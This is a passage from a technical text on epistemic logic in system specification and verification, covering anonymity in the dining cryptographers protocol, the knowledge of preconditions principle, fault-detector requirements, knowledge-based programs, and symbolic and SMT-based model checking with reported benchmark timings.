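Even with the right observables, the formula expresses less than Chaum proves. The coins are fair, so the two states Ann considers possible are equally likely. If the hidden coin landed heads 99% of the time, she would still consider both states possible and every K-formula would keep its truth value, but she could guess the payer with near certainty. If it always landed heads, only one state would remain possible and she would know who paid. With more diners, ¬K_a p_b and its counterparts for the other colleagues would also hold if Ann had narrowed the payer down to two people. To rule this out, one can require that whenever a colleague is paying, Ann considers each colleague a possible payer (¬K_a ¬p_b, and so on).

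The formula also covers only what Ann knows on her own. If Ann and Cleo pool their information and neither is paying, they can tell whether Bob is. Chaum points out that no protocol can protect one person against all the others, since anonymity requires more than one possible payer. At a larger table where only neighbours share coins, the two people next to Bob together know both of his coins, so they can work out from his announcement whether he is paying. If every pair of diners shares a coin, only all the other diners together can expose Bob. To express protection against groups, one replaces K_a with the operator D for distributed knowledge and requires ¬D p_b for every group of the size to be guarded against.

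### Acting only on what one knows

Some requirements impose conditions on knowledge without mentioning it. Suppose a bank wants its cash machines to pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but today the machine has lost its connection to the bank. It has to refuse her, because it would have the same information if her account were empty.

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses 2016) generalizes this example to the knowledge of preconditions principle. If φ is a necessary condition for agent a to do α, then so is K_a φ. The principle applies to what Moses calls conscious actions, where a's local state determines whether a does α.

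To prove this, suppose that a does α at some point without knowing φ. Then φ is false at some point where a has the same local state. Since the local state determines the action, a does α there too, so φ is not a necessary condition for α.

For a conscious action, then, G (does_a α → φ) and G (does_a α → K_a φ) are equivalent, since the second implies the first by the truth principle. An engineer can leave K_a out of the requirement, but the design must still get the information to the agent. The equivalence can fail for other actions, such as opening a door that may be locked. The door opens only if it is unlocked, but the person pushing it need not know that it is, because their local state determines whether they push but not whether the door opens.

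What an agent needs to know the precondition depends on the rest of the system. In another of Moses's examples, each agent in a network starts with a number, and agent 1 has to print the largest. Agent 1 has 75 and receives a message that agent 2 has 100. If no number can be higher than 100, agent 1 can print 100 at once. It can also print 100 if the agents form a line and each has passed on the larger of its own number and the one it received from further along. Otherwise it has to wait. In a network of four, even learning every agent's number is not enough if, as far as agent 1 knows, there might be a fifth agent. If agent 1 has a clock, it may also learn the answer from not receiving a message, provided any larger number would have reached it by now.

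The principle also gives results about several agents. Suppose one bank clerk approves a loan only if the applicant has put up collateral, and a second clerk pays out only after the first has approved. By the principle, the first clerk must know about the collateral to approve the loan, and the second must know that the first has approved it to pay out. So the second clerk must know that the first knows about the collateral. Moses proves this for a chain of any length, provided that the agents remember their own actions and the first precondition, once true, stays true. Agents that must act at the same moment need common knowledge of every precondition of their actions. This generalises the result about the two generals, who need common knowledge of the attack itself.

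### Specifying fault detectors

Spacecraft carry components that read the sensors and raise an alarm when something has broken. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, developed a language for specifying them. The engineer names a condition β, such as a fault, and an alarm A, and chooses whether A must follow β after exactly d steps, within d steps, or eventually. For the last option, the requirements are:

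- Correctness: G (A → Once β). The alarm sounds only if β has occurred.
- Completeness: G (β → F A). Whenever β occurs, the alarm eventually sounds.
- Diagnosability: G (β → F K Once β). Whenever β occurs, the detector eventually has enough information to know it.
- Maximality: G (K Once β → A). The alarm sounds as soon as the detector knows that β has occurred.

Correctness and completeness can be expressed without a knowledge operator. Neither is enough by itself, because an alarm can be correct by never sounding or complete by always sounding. No detector can be both correct and complete unless the system is diagnosable, which depends on the spacecraft and its sensors rather than on the detector.

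Bozzano and colleagues prove that a correct detector always knows that β has occurred when it raises the alarm. This is another instance of the knowledge of preconditions principle, with the alarm as the action. The detector's observations determine whether it raises the alarm, so it does the same in every run that gives it the same observations. If the detector is also maximal, then at each observation the alarm is on if and only if K Once β is true.

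Requiring diagnosability in every run is often too strict. Nobody can tell that a light bulb has burnt out until someone tries to switch it on, and in some runs nobody does. Bozzano and colleagues therefore also allow a weaker form of completeness,

G ((β ∧ F K Once β) → F A),

which requires an alarm only in those runs where the detector can come to know about the fault.

Their running example has two sensors, each with its own battery. The detector sees whether the sensors' readings agree but not the readings themselves. If there is at most one fault, it can never know which sensor is faulty. As with Ann and her colleagues, an engineer has to decide whether it is enough for the detector to know that at least one sensor is faulty, K (f₁ ∨ f₂), or whether it must know of a particular sensor that it is faulty, K f₁ ∨ K f₂. Replacing the whole unit requires only the first, while replacing a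 single sensor requires the second. The detector can diagnose a leak in the first battery in some runs. If both sensors switch to the second battery while the first is charged, and the first then runs down, it must be leaking. To diagnose the leak, the detector has to remember that the first battery was charged.

The aerospace company Thales Alenia Space tried the method on a model of the Trace Gas Orbiter, a Mars spacecraft, in a project funded by the European Space Agency. The model had 11 components and 10 possible faults. The software generated a detector with 754 states from the requirements, and a model checker confirmed it was correct. Most of the faults were not diagnosable in every run, so the project depended on the weaker form of completeness. A second project added the timing of faults and produced a detector with 2,413 states.

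### What an intruder knows about a user's knowledge

The detector's requirements involve one agent's knowledge of the system. *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies requirements about what one observer knows of another's knowledge. In its main example, a robot moves between regions, some of which have no radio signal. A control station sends the robot a message only when the station knows that the robot has a signal. An intruder who knows this policy can intercept the message if the intruder knows that the station knows the robot has a signal.

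The station and the intruder both detect when the robot crosses a bridge. The station also detects when the robot passes a red checkpoint, and the intruder detects when the robot passes a blue one. On the shortest route, the robot crosses one bridge into a region with a signal. The station then knows that the robot has a signal, and the intruder, who has observed the same crossing, knows that the station knows.

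On a longer route, the robot passes a red checkpoint, a blue one, a bridge and another red one. The station detects red, bridge, red, and knows that the robot has a signal. The intruder detects only blue and bridge, which it would also detect if the robot passed a blue checkpoint, a red one and a bridge. On that route, the station would detect only red and bridge, and would not know whether the robot had a signal. The intruder therefore does not know that the station knows, and the message is safe.

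Let s mean that the robot has a signal, and write K_u for the station (the user) and K_i for the intruder. The requirement that every route be safe in this way is

G ¬K_i K_u s.

Cui and colleagues call this kind of requirement high-order opacity. Hiding s from the intruder would be enough here, since K_i K_u s implies K_i s. Hiding s would not be enough if the intruder also had to be kept from learning that the user knows *whether* s is true. For example, the robot in the corridor never knows there is an obstacle, but it always knows that the operator knows whether there is one.

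Requirements can also describe what one agent knows about another's knowledge. A user may be willing to let a secret s leak as long as the user notices, which gives G (K_i s → K_u K_i s). Two partners who cannot talk to each other may also need this kind of knowledge. For example, a robot may transmit only when it knows it has a signal, and a station may save energy by listening only when it knows that the robot is ready. The station must then always know whether the robot knows it has a signal, which is written G Kw_u K_r s. The formula G K_u K_r s would instead require the robot to know at all times that it has a signal.

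To check such a requirement, Cui and colleagues track which states the first observer considers possible, and then what the second observer considers possible about that set of states. In general this takes doubly exponential time in the size of the system. For several requirements, including high-order opacity, they found methods that take only exponential time.

### Programs that test for knowledge

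Since agents have to know the preconditions of their actions, one can also write a knowledge-based program, which contains tests of what an agent knows, such as "if K_a φ, do α". In the muddy children puzzle, for example, each child follows the program "if you know whether you are muddy, say yes; otherwise say no".

Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, discuss a sender S that must get one bit to a receiver R over a line that may lose messages. S repeats the program "if K_S Kw_R bit, do nothing; otherwise send the bit" forever, where the test means that S knows that R knows the bit's value. The program suits many kinds of line. If messages can get lost, S keeps sending until it gets an acknowledgement, and if they always arrive at once, S can stop after the first. If the test were written as K_S K_R (bit = 0 ∨ bit = 1) instead, S would never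 send anything, because R always knows that a bit is 0 or 1.

An ordinary computer cannot run a knowledge-based program directly, because its meaning is circular. The agents' actions depend on what they know, what they know depends on which runs are possible, and which runs are possible depends on their actions. The usual solution is to start with an ordinary program, without knowledge tests, work out all its runs, and then evaluate the knowledge tests in those runs. The ordinary program implements the knowledge-based program if it always takes the actions that the knowledge-based program prescribes for the results.

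Some knowledge-based programs have no implementation. van der Meyden, in *Knowledge-Based Programs*, gives an example with a bit that starts at 0 and that only the agent can change:

if K ¬F (bit = 1), set the bit to 1.

Under this rule, an agent that knows the bit will never be 1 must set it to 1. If an implementation sets the bit at some point, the agent did not know that the bit would never be 1, so it should not have set it. If the implementation never sets the bit, the agent knows that the bit will stay 0, so it should set it.

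This can happen in realistic programs too. Suppose that messages between S and R always arrive after exactly five rounds. A sender that waits for an acknowledgement sends the bit ten times, and one that stops when it knows that the bit has arrived sends it five times. Once is enough, so it seems better to stop as soon as S knows that R will *eventually* receive the bit:

if K_S F received, do nothing; otherwise send the bit.

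But if S is about to send the bit, S knows that R will receive it and so should not send it. If S never sends the bit, S knows that R will never receive it and so should send it. The problem with this program went unnoticed for several months in a draft of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*. Halpern and Moses repair the program by having S check whether R would still receive the bit if S did not send it now. With this counterfactual test, S sends the bit once.

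Other knowledge-based programs have several implementations that behave differently. In another of van der Meyden's examples, a robot moves along a line from the left and should stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor can be off by one in either direction, and it has no memory or clock. The program is "if you know that you are at 2, 3 or 4, stop". Two ordinary programs implement it:

- *Stop if the sensor reads 3.* A robot at position 4 may get a reading of 4 or 5 and drive on to position 5. A reading of 4 is therefore compatible with being at 5, so the robot does not know that it is in the right place and is correct not to stop.
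- *Stop if the sensor reads 3, 4 or 5.* At position 4, the sensor can only give one of these readings, so the robot never gets past 4. A reading of 4 or 5 then guarantees that it is in the right place, and it is correct to stop.

In each case, the robot's policy is justified by facts that the policy itself makes true. Both programs stop the robot only in the right place, but the first may never stop it. An engineer who wants to exclude the first program must add the requirement that the robot eventually stops (F stopped). Van der Meyden concludes that knowledge-based programs are more like specifications than programs.

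A program's behaviour is unique under conditions that cover many practical cases. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues gave a sufficient condition in *Knowledge-based programs*. Van der Meyden's version applies when the tests contain no temporal operators, every agent has a clock, and any finite beginning of a run can continue. What the agents know at the start then determines their first actions, which determine the possible states at the next step, and so on. The muddy children meet these conditions because they answer in rounds. The sender's faulty program does not meet them because its test refers to the future, and the robot's program does not because the robot has no clock.

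*A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* discusses Sanders's objection that a knowledge-based program may meet a requirement but fail it when we assume more about the initial state. For example, suppose a guard checks a door only if they don't know whether it is locked. If we assume that every run starts with the door locked, the guard will never check it, so the program fails a requirement that the guard eventually checks the door. The note replies that whether this counts as a failure depends on what it means for a program to satisfy a specification, and that Sanders's claim is false under one of two possible definitions.

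*Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) describes a partly automated method for finding an implementation and applies it to anonymous broadcasting. An engineer replaces each knowledge test with a variable that the agent can see, and guesses a concrete condition for it, such as "the sensor reads 3". A model checker then tests whether the condition is true exactly when the agent has the required knowledge. If it isn't, the engineer revises the guess and checks again.

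## Checking knowledge properties by computer

A model checker takes a formula and a description of a system, and finds the system's states where the formula is true. For a system with a few states, this is no harder than filling in the tables we have done by hand. Most work on model checkers deals with systems that have too many states to list.

### The labelling algorithm

The basic algorithm finds the states the system can reach and groups them by what each agent observes. It then works through the subformulas from the innermost outward, labeling the states where each one is true.

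In the earlier example, Alice sends Bob a message and Bob acknowledges it. The states are numbered 0 to 4 by how many events have happened (sending, receipt, acknowledgement, receipt of the acknowledgement). The algorithm starts with state 0, repeatedly adds every state that can follow one it already has, and stops when it finds nothing new. It finds states 1 to 4 but never reaches the other 11 assignments to the four variables, so nobody has to write the constraint that excludes them by hand.

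Grouping the states by observation gives {0}, {1, 2, 3} and {4} for Alice, and {0, 1}, {2} and {3, 4} for Bob. Let s mean that Alice has sent the message. To find out where Bob knows that Alice knows that Bob knows s, the algorithm fills in this table from the top:

| Subformula | How to label it | States |
|---|---|---|
| s | look up the value of s | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| K_B s | take Bob's groups that lie wholly inside the row above | 2, 3, 4 |
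| K_A K_B s | take Alice's groups that lie wholly inside the row above | 4 |
| K_B K_A K_B s | take Bob's groups that lie wholly inside the row above | none |

The other connectives are easier. A state gets the label ¬φ if it lacks the label φ, and the label φ ∧ ψ if it has both φ and ψ. For EF φ ("on some continuation, eventually φ"), the algorithm first gives the label EF φ to every state where φ is true. It then gives the same label to every state with a successor labelled EF φ, and repeats this second step until no new state gets the label.

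Each subformula needs about one pass through the states. EF may need a few more steps, but a good implementation visits each transition only once. So for memoryless agents, the running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula and the size of the system.

Perfect recall needs more states, which van der Meyden obtains by giving each variable v a separate copy for each time (v⁰, v¹, v² and so on). A single assignment to these copies then describes a whole run up to a fixed time. An agent with perfect recall and a clock observes every copy, up to the present, of each variable it can see. Two runs are indistinguishable to the agent exactly when they agree on the copies it observes, so the labelling works as before, with runs in place of states.

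### Why the states are too many to list

Each additional true-or-false variable can double the number of states, so n variables can give 2ⁿ states. The table of three cryptographers had 32 admissible states. If 100 cryptographers sit in a ring and each shares a coin with each neighbour, there are 101 possible payers (counting the NSA) and 2¹⁰⁰ ways for the coins to land. That makes about 10³² states, too many for any computer to label one at a time.

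Symbolic model checkers avoid listing states one by one by storing a set of states as a formula that is true in exactly those states. Many of them keep the formula as a binary decision diagram, the kind of merged truth table that van Benthem and colleagues use to store constraints. For example, the exclusive-or of 100 variables is true in half of all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, but its diagram needs only 199 decision points, because the only information needed from the earlier variables is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

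Every step of the labelling algorithm has a counterpart for diagrams. Union and intersection of sets become "or" and "and". For knowledge, Mulhern, in *Epistemic Logic with SMCDEL*, gives a method that works for any relation between states:

1. Take the states where φ is false.
2. Find the pairs of states (s, t) where the agent in s considers t possible and t is one of those states.
3. Keep only the first member of each pair. These are the states in which the agent considers it possible that φ is false.
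4. Remove them from the set of admissible states. The agent knows φ in all the states that remain.

When an agent's knowledge is defined by the variables it observes, one can quantify over the variables it does not observe instead of using pairs of states it cannot distinguish. The calculation that turned K_r ¬o into ¬c used this method.

### Three symbolic checkers

MCMAS, MCK and SMCDEL are well-known symbolic checkers that differ mainly in how the user describes a system. MCMAS takes an interpreted system, so the user writes out each agent's local states, its actions and the protocol that connects them. MCK takes a short program for each agent and a list of the variables that the agent observes. It can treat agents as memoryless or give them perfect recall. According to van der Meyden, in 2016 it was the only symbolic checker that handled perfect recall.

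SMCDEL handles settings where announcements and similar events change what agents know. A description lists the variables, a "law" that every state satisfies, and the variables each agent observes. For the corridor, the variables are o and c, the law is o → c, the robot observes c and the operator observes o. At its core, the program translates each formula about knowledge or announcements into a propositional formula, which it stores as a decision diagram (Gattinger 2015, *SMCDEL*). Earlier checkers for this logic were all explicit, meaning that they list the states. On standard benchmark puzzles, van Benthem and colleagues found the symbolic method much faster.

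One of Mulhern's examples has two variables, 1 and 2, with no restrictions on their values, and two agents who both observe only variable 1. Neither agent initially knows whether variable 2 is true. SMCDEL computes that both agents know variable 2 is true once this is publicly announced. Two states remain after the announcement, one for each value of variable 1, and the agents can tell them apart.

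Van der Meyden puts the practical limit for decision diagrams at 100 to 200 variables. Checks that assume perfect recall reach this limit quickly because every variable needs a copy for each point in time. The same check can also take far longer on one run than on the next, so van der Meyden ran each experiment three times and reported the fastest.

### Dropping variables that make no difference

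A checker can often leave out many of the variables. For example, it can leave out the warning light from earlier, which gives the robot no new information because it is on exactly when c is true.

The general idea is conditional independence, which van der Meyden borrows from probability theory. It extends the independence we defined earlier to cases where some values are already fixed. Let X, Y and Z be sets of variables. X is independent of Y given Z if, for any two admissible states u and v that agree on Z, some admissible state agrees with u on X and Z and with v on Y and Z. Once the values in Z are fixed, the values in Y don't further restrict those in X. In the example, X contains o, Y contains the light and Z contains c. The definition doesn't involve probabilities because it depends only on which combinations of values are possible.

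To decide which variables matter for a formula, van der Meyden works from the inside out:

- For a basic fact p, only p matters.
- For ¬φ, the variables that matter are those for φ. For φ ∧ ψ, they are those for φ together with those for ψ.
- For K_a φ, keep the variables that matter for φ and add a subset U of O_a. U has to include any variables in O_a that already matter for φ, and the variables that matter for φ must be independent of the rest of O_a given U.

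Van der Meyden proves that a checker can then delete all other variables without changing the formula's truth value in any state. The whole of O_a meets the condition, so a suitable U always exists, but a smaller U saves more work.

Testing independence directly would mean going through the states, which the checker is designed to avoid, so van der Meyden uses a graph of the program. The graph has an arrow to each variable from every variable the program uses to compute it. The method discards variables that are not used, directly or indirectly, to compute the ones in question, links any two variables that help to compute the same third one, and then ignores the direction of the arrows. If every path from the variables in φ to the rest of O_a goes through U, the independence holds. A search of the graph finds the smallest such U in time proportional to the size of the graph. The test can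 miss an independence that holds for some other reason, but then the checker only keeps a variable it could have deleted.

With three dining cryptographers, the program has 48 variables, because each diner has four variables and each variable needs a copy for each of four moments. MCK's earlier algorithm built a diagram with 24 variables, and the new one needs 9. One of the variables it deletes is Ann's own announcement, which she could work out from the coins she sees and whether she is paying.

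The table compares MCK's running times with and without the deletions for some of the largest cases that van der Meyden tried both ways.

| Example | Property | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 dining cryptographers | a diner does not learn which colleague paid | 2,775 s | 0.05 s |
| encrypted message of 40 bits | an eavesdropper does not learn the first bit | 750 s | 0.07 s |
| message with a delay of up to 17 steps | Alice knows that Bob knows, and so on to five levels, that it has arrived | 1,598 s | 0.27 s |
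| anonymous broadcast by 4 agents | at the end, an agent's "received a 1" bit is set exactly when it knows that another agent is trying to send a 1 | 96 s | 0.11 s |
| choice between two 20-bit messages | the receiver does not learn the first bit of the other message | 149 s | 1.09 s |
| choice between two 20-bit messages | the receiver does not learn any bit of the other message | 184 s | 342 s |

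For the encrypted message, the checker detects that the first bit is independent of the others and deletes them, so it checks the same small model however long the message is. With these deletions, MCK could also check the dining cryptographers protocol with 100 participants in under 10 seconds.

The last two rows concern the same protocol, in which Bob chooses one of Alice's two messages to receive. A formula about every bit of the other message leaves fewer variables to delete, and from 18 bits upwards the analysis made the check slower. Van der Meyden could not say exactly why the slowdown starts there. For the broadcast protocol with 5 agents, the old method took more than two hours and the new one took half a second, but with 9 agents the new one also took more than two hours.

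Van der Meyden says that some of the examples were chosen because variables can be deleted from them, though all the examples come from earlier work by others. In the worst case, no variables can be deleted. The programs also had no loops or conditional steps, and each formula concerned a single moment.

### Checking programs with numbers in them

Decision diagrams work with variables that are true or false. Ordinary programs also have variables that hold whole numbers or text, and these may have infinitely many values. For such programs, one can translate the question into first-order logic and give it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true and can reason about arithmetic and other kinds of data. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".)

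Gorogiannis, Raimondi and Boureanu (2017), in *A Novel Symbolic Approach to Verifying Epistemic Properties of Programs*, applied this method to formulas about what one agent knows after a program has run. Rajaona and colleagues (2023) extended it to several agents, to knowledge about other agents' knowledge, and to what agents know before the program runs. They call the result a program-epistemic logic.

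Each variable in this logic carries the group of agents who can see it. If x is labelled with the group {Ann, Bob}, it belongs to O_a and O_b and to no other agent's set. The formula □_P φ means that φ is true whenever the program P finishes, and it can go on either side of K:

- □_P K_a φ means that after P, a knows φ.
- K_a □_P φ means that a knows now that φ will be true after P.

Suppose h is a secret bit, Ann sees x but not h, and P is the instruction x := h. After P, Ann knows whether h is 1, so □_P Kw_a (h = 1) is true. Before P, she knows that x will equal h, so K_a □_P (x = h) is true. K_a □_P (x = 1) is false, since she cannot yet tell what x will be, but □_P K_a (x = 1) is true if h is 1.

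In this logic, K_a □_P φ always implies □_P K_a φ because agents remember everything they have seen, which is also why the law K_a X φ → X K_a φ holds. To ensure this, when a program assigns a new value to x, the logic keeps the old value in a fresh variable that the same agents can see. If the program above continues with x := 0, Ann's screen shows 0 whatever the secret was, but the fresh variable still holds h, so she still knows h.

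### Working backwards through a program

To evaluate □_P α, Rajaona and colleagues calculate the weakest precondition of P for α, written wp(P, α). This is the condition that is true in exactly those starting states from which P, if it finishes, is certain to make α true. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced weakest preconditions in the 1970s to verify ordinary programs. There is one rule for each kind of instruction:

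| Instruction | What it does | Weakest precondition for α |
|---|---|---|
| P; Q | runs P and then Q | wp(P, wp(Q, α)) |
| P ⊔ Q | runs either P or Q | wp(P, α) ∧ wp(Q, α) |
| new k · P | creates k with an arbitrary value and runs P | ∀k wp(P, α) |
| β? | continues only if β is true | [β]α |
| x := e | gives x the value of e | ∀k [k = e] α′, where α′ is α with k in place of x |

The first three rules are close to the usual ones. A test, however, works like a public announcement, because everyone sees the program continue past it and learns that β was true. The test β may contain knowledge operators, so the language covers some knowledge-based programs. These programs avoid the circularity that makes other knowledge-based programs impossible to run, because a test cannot refer to the future and the instructions before it already determine the possible states.

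The rule for an assignment x := e also differs from Dijkstra's, which replaces x by e in the formula. Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2024), in *An SMT-based Approach to the Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs*, show why Dijkstra's rule fails with the program x := h, where h is secret. The formula K_a (h = 0), which means that Ann knows that h = 0, does not contain x, so Dijkstra's rule leaves it unchanged. Ann would then know the secret after the program only if she knew it before, and a checker that used the rule would miss the leak.

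In the new rule, k stands for the value that x is about to get, and the agents who see x also see k. The rule gives ∀k [k = h] K_a (h = 0). To turn this into first-order logic, we treat the announcement as an added constraint and K_a as a quantifier over h, the variable that Ann does not see:

∀k (k = h → ∀h (k = h → h = 0))
= ∀k (k = h → k = 0)
= (h = 0)

After the program runs, Ann knows that the secret is 0 in exactly the cases where it is 0. For Bob, who sees neither x nor h, the inner quantifier also ranges over k. Its range includes the case where k and h are both 1, so the whole formula is false and Bob learns nothing.

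### The translation and the solver

The full translation combines these rules with ones we have already used. Let θ be the constraint on the starting states.

- K_a α becomes ∀N_a (θ → α), where N_a contains the variables that a does not see.
- [β]α becomes β → α, with β added to the constraint θ while we translate α.
- □_P α becomes the translation of wp(P, α).

The translation leaves "not", "and" and "or" unchanged. It works inwards through the formula until no knowledge operators or programs remain. Rajaona and colleagues prove that the original formula is true in every state that satisfies θ if and only if its translation is.

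The solver then looks for a state in which θ is true and the translation is false. The property holds if no such state exists, and any such state is a counterexample that the engineer can inspect. The solver may fail to find an answer, because no algorithm can decide every first-order formula about addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

### What the method assumes

The agents in this logic know the text of the program, and each remembers every value it has seen. Programs cannot contain loops. The logic also makes an assumption about the choice P ⊔ Q that engineers are more likely to miss than the others: it adds a variable that records whether P or Q ran, and *all* agents can see that variable.

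Suppose an engineer models a secret coin toss as (h := 0) ⊔ (h := 1), where nobody can see h. Every agent sees which side of the choice the program took, and therefore knows h. The engineer should instead create the coin with "new" and list the agents who may see it. Conditionals reveal secrets in the same way. The language defines "if β then P else Q" as a choice between two tested branches, so every agent learns whether β was true, even if P and Q do the same thing.

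If an agent sees less than a model assumes, a secrecy requirement that holds in the model still holds for the real agent, because the real agent cannot know more facts than the modelled one. However, a requirement that an agent learns something can hold in the model and fail in reality. For example, a checker could confirm that Bob will know a fault has occurred when the real Bob cannot see which branch ran.

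Gorogiannis and colleagues assumed the opposite, that agents have no memory and cannot see how choices turn out. Rajaona and colleagues leave the cases in between to future work. The assumption that everybody has read the program can also be dropped in principle. *Automatically Verifying Expressive Epistemic Properties of Programs*, by Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, presents a related logic that covers settings where the program's text is not public.

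### The timings for the dining cryptographers

The main experiment uses Chaum's protocol with the diners in a ring. The table shows how long the solver Z3 took on four formulas about one diner, here called Ann. In the formulas, "result" means the combined result of all the announcements. The experimenters stopped any run after 600 seconds.

| Formula | 10 diners | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
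| Anonymity: after the protocol, if Ann did not pay, she knows that nobody at the table did or does not know who did | 0.05 s | 31 s | stopped | stopped |
| After the protocol, Ann knows that the result is 1 exactly when a diner paid | 0.01 s | 0.05 s | 0.15 s | 1.27 s |
| After the protocol, Ann knows that her neighbour paid (false, as it should be) | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 0.07 s | 0.30 s |
| Ann knows beforehand that the result will be 1 exactly when a diner paid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 0.07 s | 0.30 s |

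These figures are the same in the 2022 preprint by Belardinelli and colleagues and in the 2023 paper. They depend on the solver. A different solver, CVC5, needed 42 seconds on the second formula with 200 diners.

The experimenters also reimplemented the 2017 method and ran it on the same machine. It took 4.86 seconds to check anonymity for 10 diners and did not finish for 50, but it was slightly faster on the second formula with 200 diners. The 2017 method cannot express the fourth formula, because K_a comes before the program in that formula. The anonymity comparison is less certain, because the reimplementation did not reproduce the speeds that Gorogiannis and colleagues reported, and the two differed most on this formula.

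### The coins cancel

In the experiment, the whole protocol is a single assignment. With p_i for "diner i paid" and c_i for the coin between diner i and the next one, it is

result := (p₁ ⊕ c_n ⊕ c₁) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ c₁ ⊕ c₂) ⊕ … ⊕ (p_n ⊕ c_{n−1} ⊕ c_n).

Each bracket is what one diner announces, but the diners in this model see only the result, as we noted earlier. The coins cancel out just as they did for three diners, so the assignment is equivalent to

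result := p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ … ⊕ p_n.

At most one diner paid, so the result is 1 if one of them did and 0 otherwise. The program the solver checked is therefore equivalent to one in which a trusted waiter tells the table whether a diner paid. If Ann has at least two colleagues, she cannot learn from this which of them paid. This short argument works for any number of diners, including the 100 for which the solver ran out of time.

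The dining cryptographers check would have given the same result if every coin had two heads, or if every diner could see every coin. The timings still measure how fast the solver handles long formulas with quantifiers and exclusive-ors, but testing whether the announcements reveal who paid requires a model that includes the announcements.

Such a model is easy to write, with one variable for each announcement that everyone can see. Van der Meyden's programs for MCK have these variables, so the 10 seconds for 100 diners is the time for checking the protocol itself. The two experiments ran on different machines, so their times are only roughly comparable. In the language of Rajaona and colleagues, the same model would need n assignments instead of one. They give no timings for it, and each assignment would add another quantifier to the formula.

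### Cheryl's birthday

The formulas about the diners concern only what one person knows. To test knowledge about knowledge, Rajaona and colleagues used the Cheryl's birthday puzzle, in which Albert has heard the month and Bernard the day. There are ten possible dates, and the conversation goes as follows:

| Statement | Dates left |
|---|---|
| Albert does not know the date, but knows that Bernard doesn't either | July 14, July 16, August 14, August 15, August 17 |
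| Bernard did not know at first, but does now | July 16, August 15, August 17 |
| Albert now knows too | July 16 |

The first row is the step we worked out earlier from the list of dates. Bernard can then name the month unless the day is 14, which is still possible in both July and August. Albert, who has heard only the month, can name the day if the month is July but not if it is August.

The model has two whole-number variables, m for the month and d for the day, and a constraint that lists the ten dates. "Albert knows the day" is written ∃v K_a (d = v), which means that there is some number v that Albert knows to be the day. The position of ∃ matters, because K_a ∃v (d = v) means only that Albert knows the birthday falls on *some* day, which is true from the start.

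The announcement formula [β]α is true in any state where β is false, so a solver looking for Cheryl's birthday could return a date for which Albert's statement would have been false. Rajaona and colleagues instead use ⟨β⟩α, which means that β is true and that α is true after β is announced. In the translation, "β → α" becomes "β ∧ α".

Bernard's statement refers to two different moments. Write A for Albert's first statement and Kv_b m for "Bernard knows the month". Bernard's statement is then

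¬Kv_b m ∧ ⟨A⟩ Kv_b m,

meaning that he does not know the month, but does once Albert has said A. Since this formula already contains Albert's announcement, the puzzle comes down to finding a date on which Bernard's statement is true and Albert knows the day after hearing it.

Writing out the translation by hand would be tedious and error-prone, so Rajaona and colleagues wrote a program that did it in 0.1 seconds. CVC5 then found the date in 0.6 seconds and Z3 in 1.28 seconds. The researchers describe this as the first solution of the puzzle with an SMT solver. It shows that the translation can handle nested knowledge, announcements and numbers in a single formula, but because the puzzle has only ten dates, it doesn't show how the running time grows with the size of the problem.

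## Knowing that a winning strategy exists and knowing which one it is

Albert knows from the start that Cheryl's birthday falls on some day, but he learns which day only after hearing Bernard. The same difference affects what an agent can do. In the late 1970s the AI researcher Robert Moore (not the philosopher behind Moore sentences) studied what an agent needs to know to carry out an action, and opening a safe has become the standard example. Anyone standing in front of a safe knows that some combination opens it, but to open it they need to know which combination that is.

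### Controlling one variable without seeing another

The 2011 logic of van der Hoek and colleagues specifies which variables each agent controls as well as which it sees. The formula ◇_a φ means that a can make φ true by setting its own variables while the others stay fixed. In one of their examples, agent 1 controls and sees p but does not see q. Agent 1 wants p and q to have different values (p ⊕ q).

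Every assignment is admissible in this logic, so K₁ amounts to "for all values of q", and ◇₁ amounts to "for some value of p". The order of the two operators then decides the result:

K₁ ◇₁ (p ⊕ q) = ∀q ∃p (p ⊕ q) = ⊤
◇₁ K₁ (p ⊕ q) = ∃p ∀q (p ⊕ q) = ⊥

Whatever q is, some value of p differs from it, so agent 1 knows that it can make the two differ. But no value of p differs from both values of q, so agent 1 cannot choose a value that lets it know they differ. Agent 2 controls q and sees both variables, so ◇₂ K₂ (p ⊕ q) is true. Opening the safe is like agent 1's problem, except that the number dialled has to match the hidden value.

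### A logic of what agents can bring about

Setting a variable takes one step, while most plans take several. In 1997 Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to describe what agents can achieve over time. A strategy assigns an action to every possible history, and for a group of agents Γ, called a coalition,

M, s ⊨ ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ if and only if there are strategies, one for each member of Γ, such that ψ is true on every run from s on which the members follow these strategies.

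The agents outside Γ may do anything, so ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬crash means that the robot can make sure it never crashes, whatever the others do. ATL includes the branching-time operators as special cases, since ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on every continuation", and ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ means "on some continuation" when Γ contains every agent.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003), in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, added knowledge operators and called the result ATEL. It can express, for instance, that a can tell b whatever it knows: K_a φ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ. They also tried to state what an agent must know to open a safe. Let k mean that the combination is a particular number. The formula

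⟨⟨a⟩⟩F open → K_a k

is too strong, because an agent that does not know the combination today may find it out tomorrow. They preferred

(¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open) U K_a k,

which means that a cannot open the safe at the next step until it knows the combination.

Whether a model of a safe satisfies this formula depends on which strategies the semantics allows. ATEL's first semantics let an agent's strategy depend on the whole state, including the parts the agent cannot see. One such strategy is "dial whatever the combination is". It makes ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open true even when the agent does not know the combination, so the requirement fails.

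### Strategies that nobody could follow

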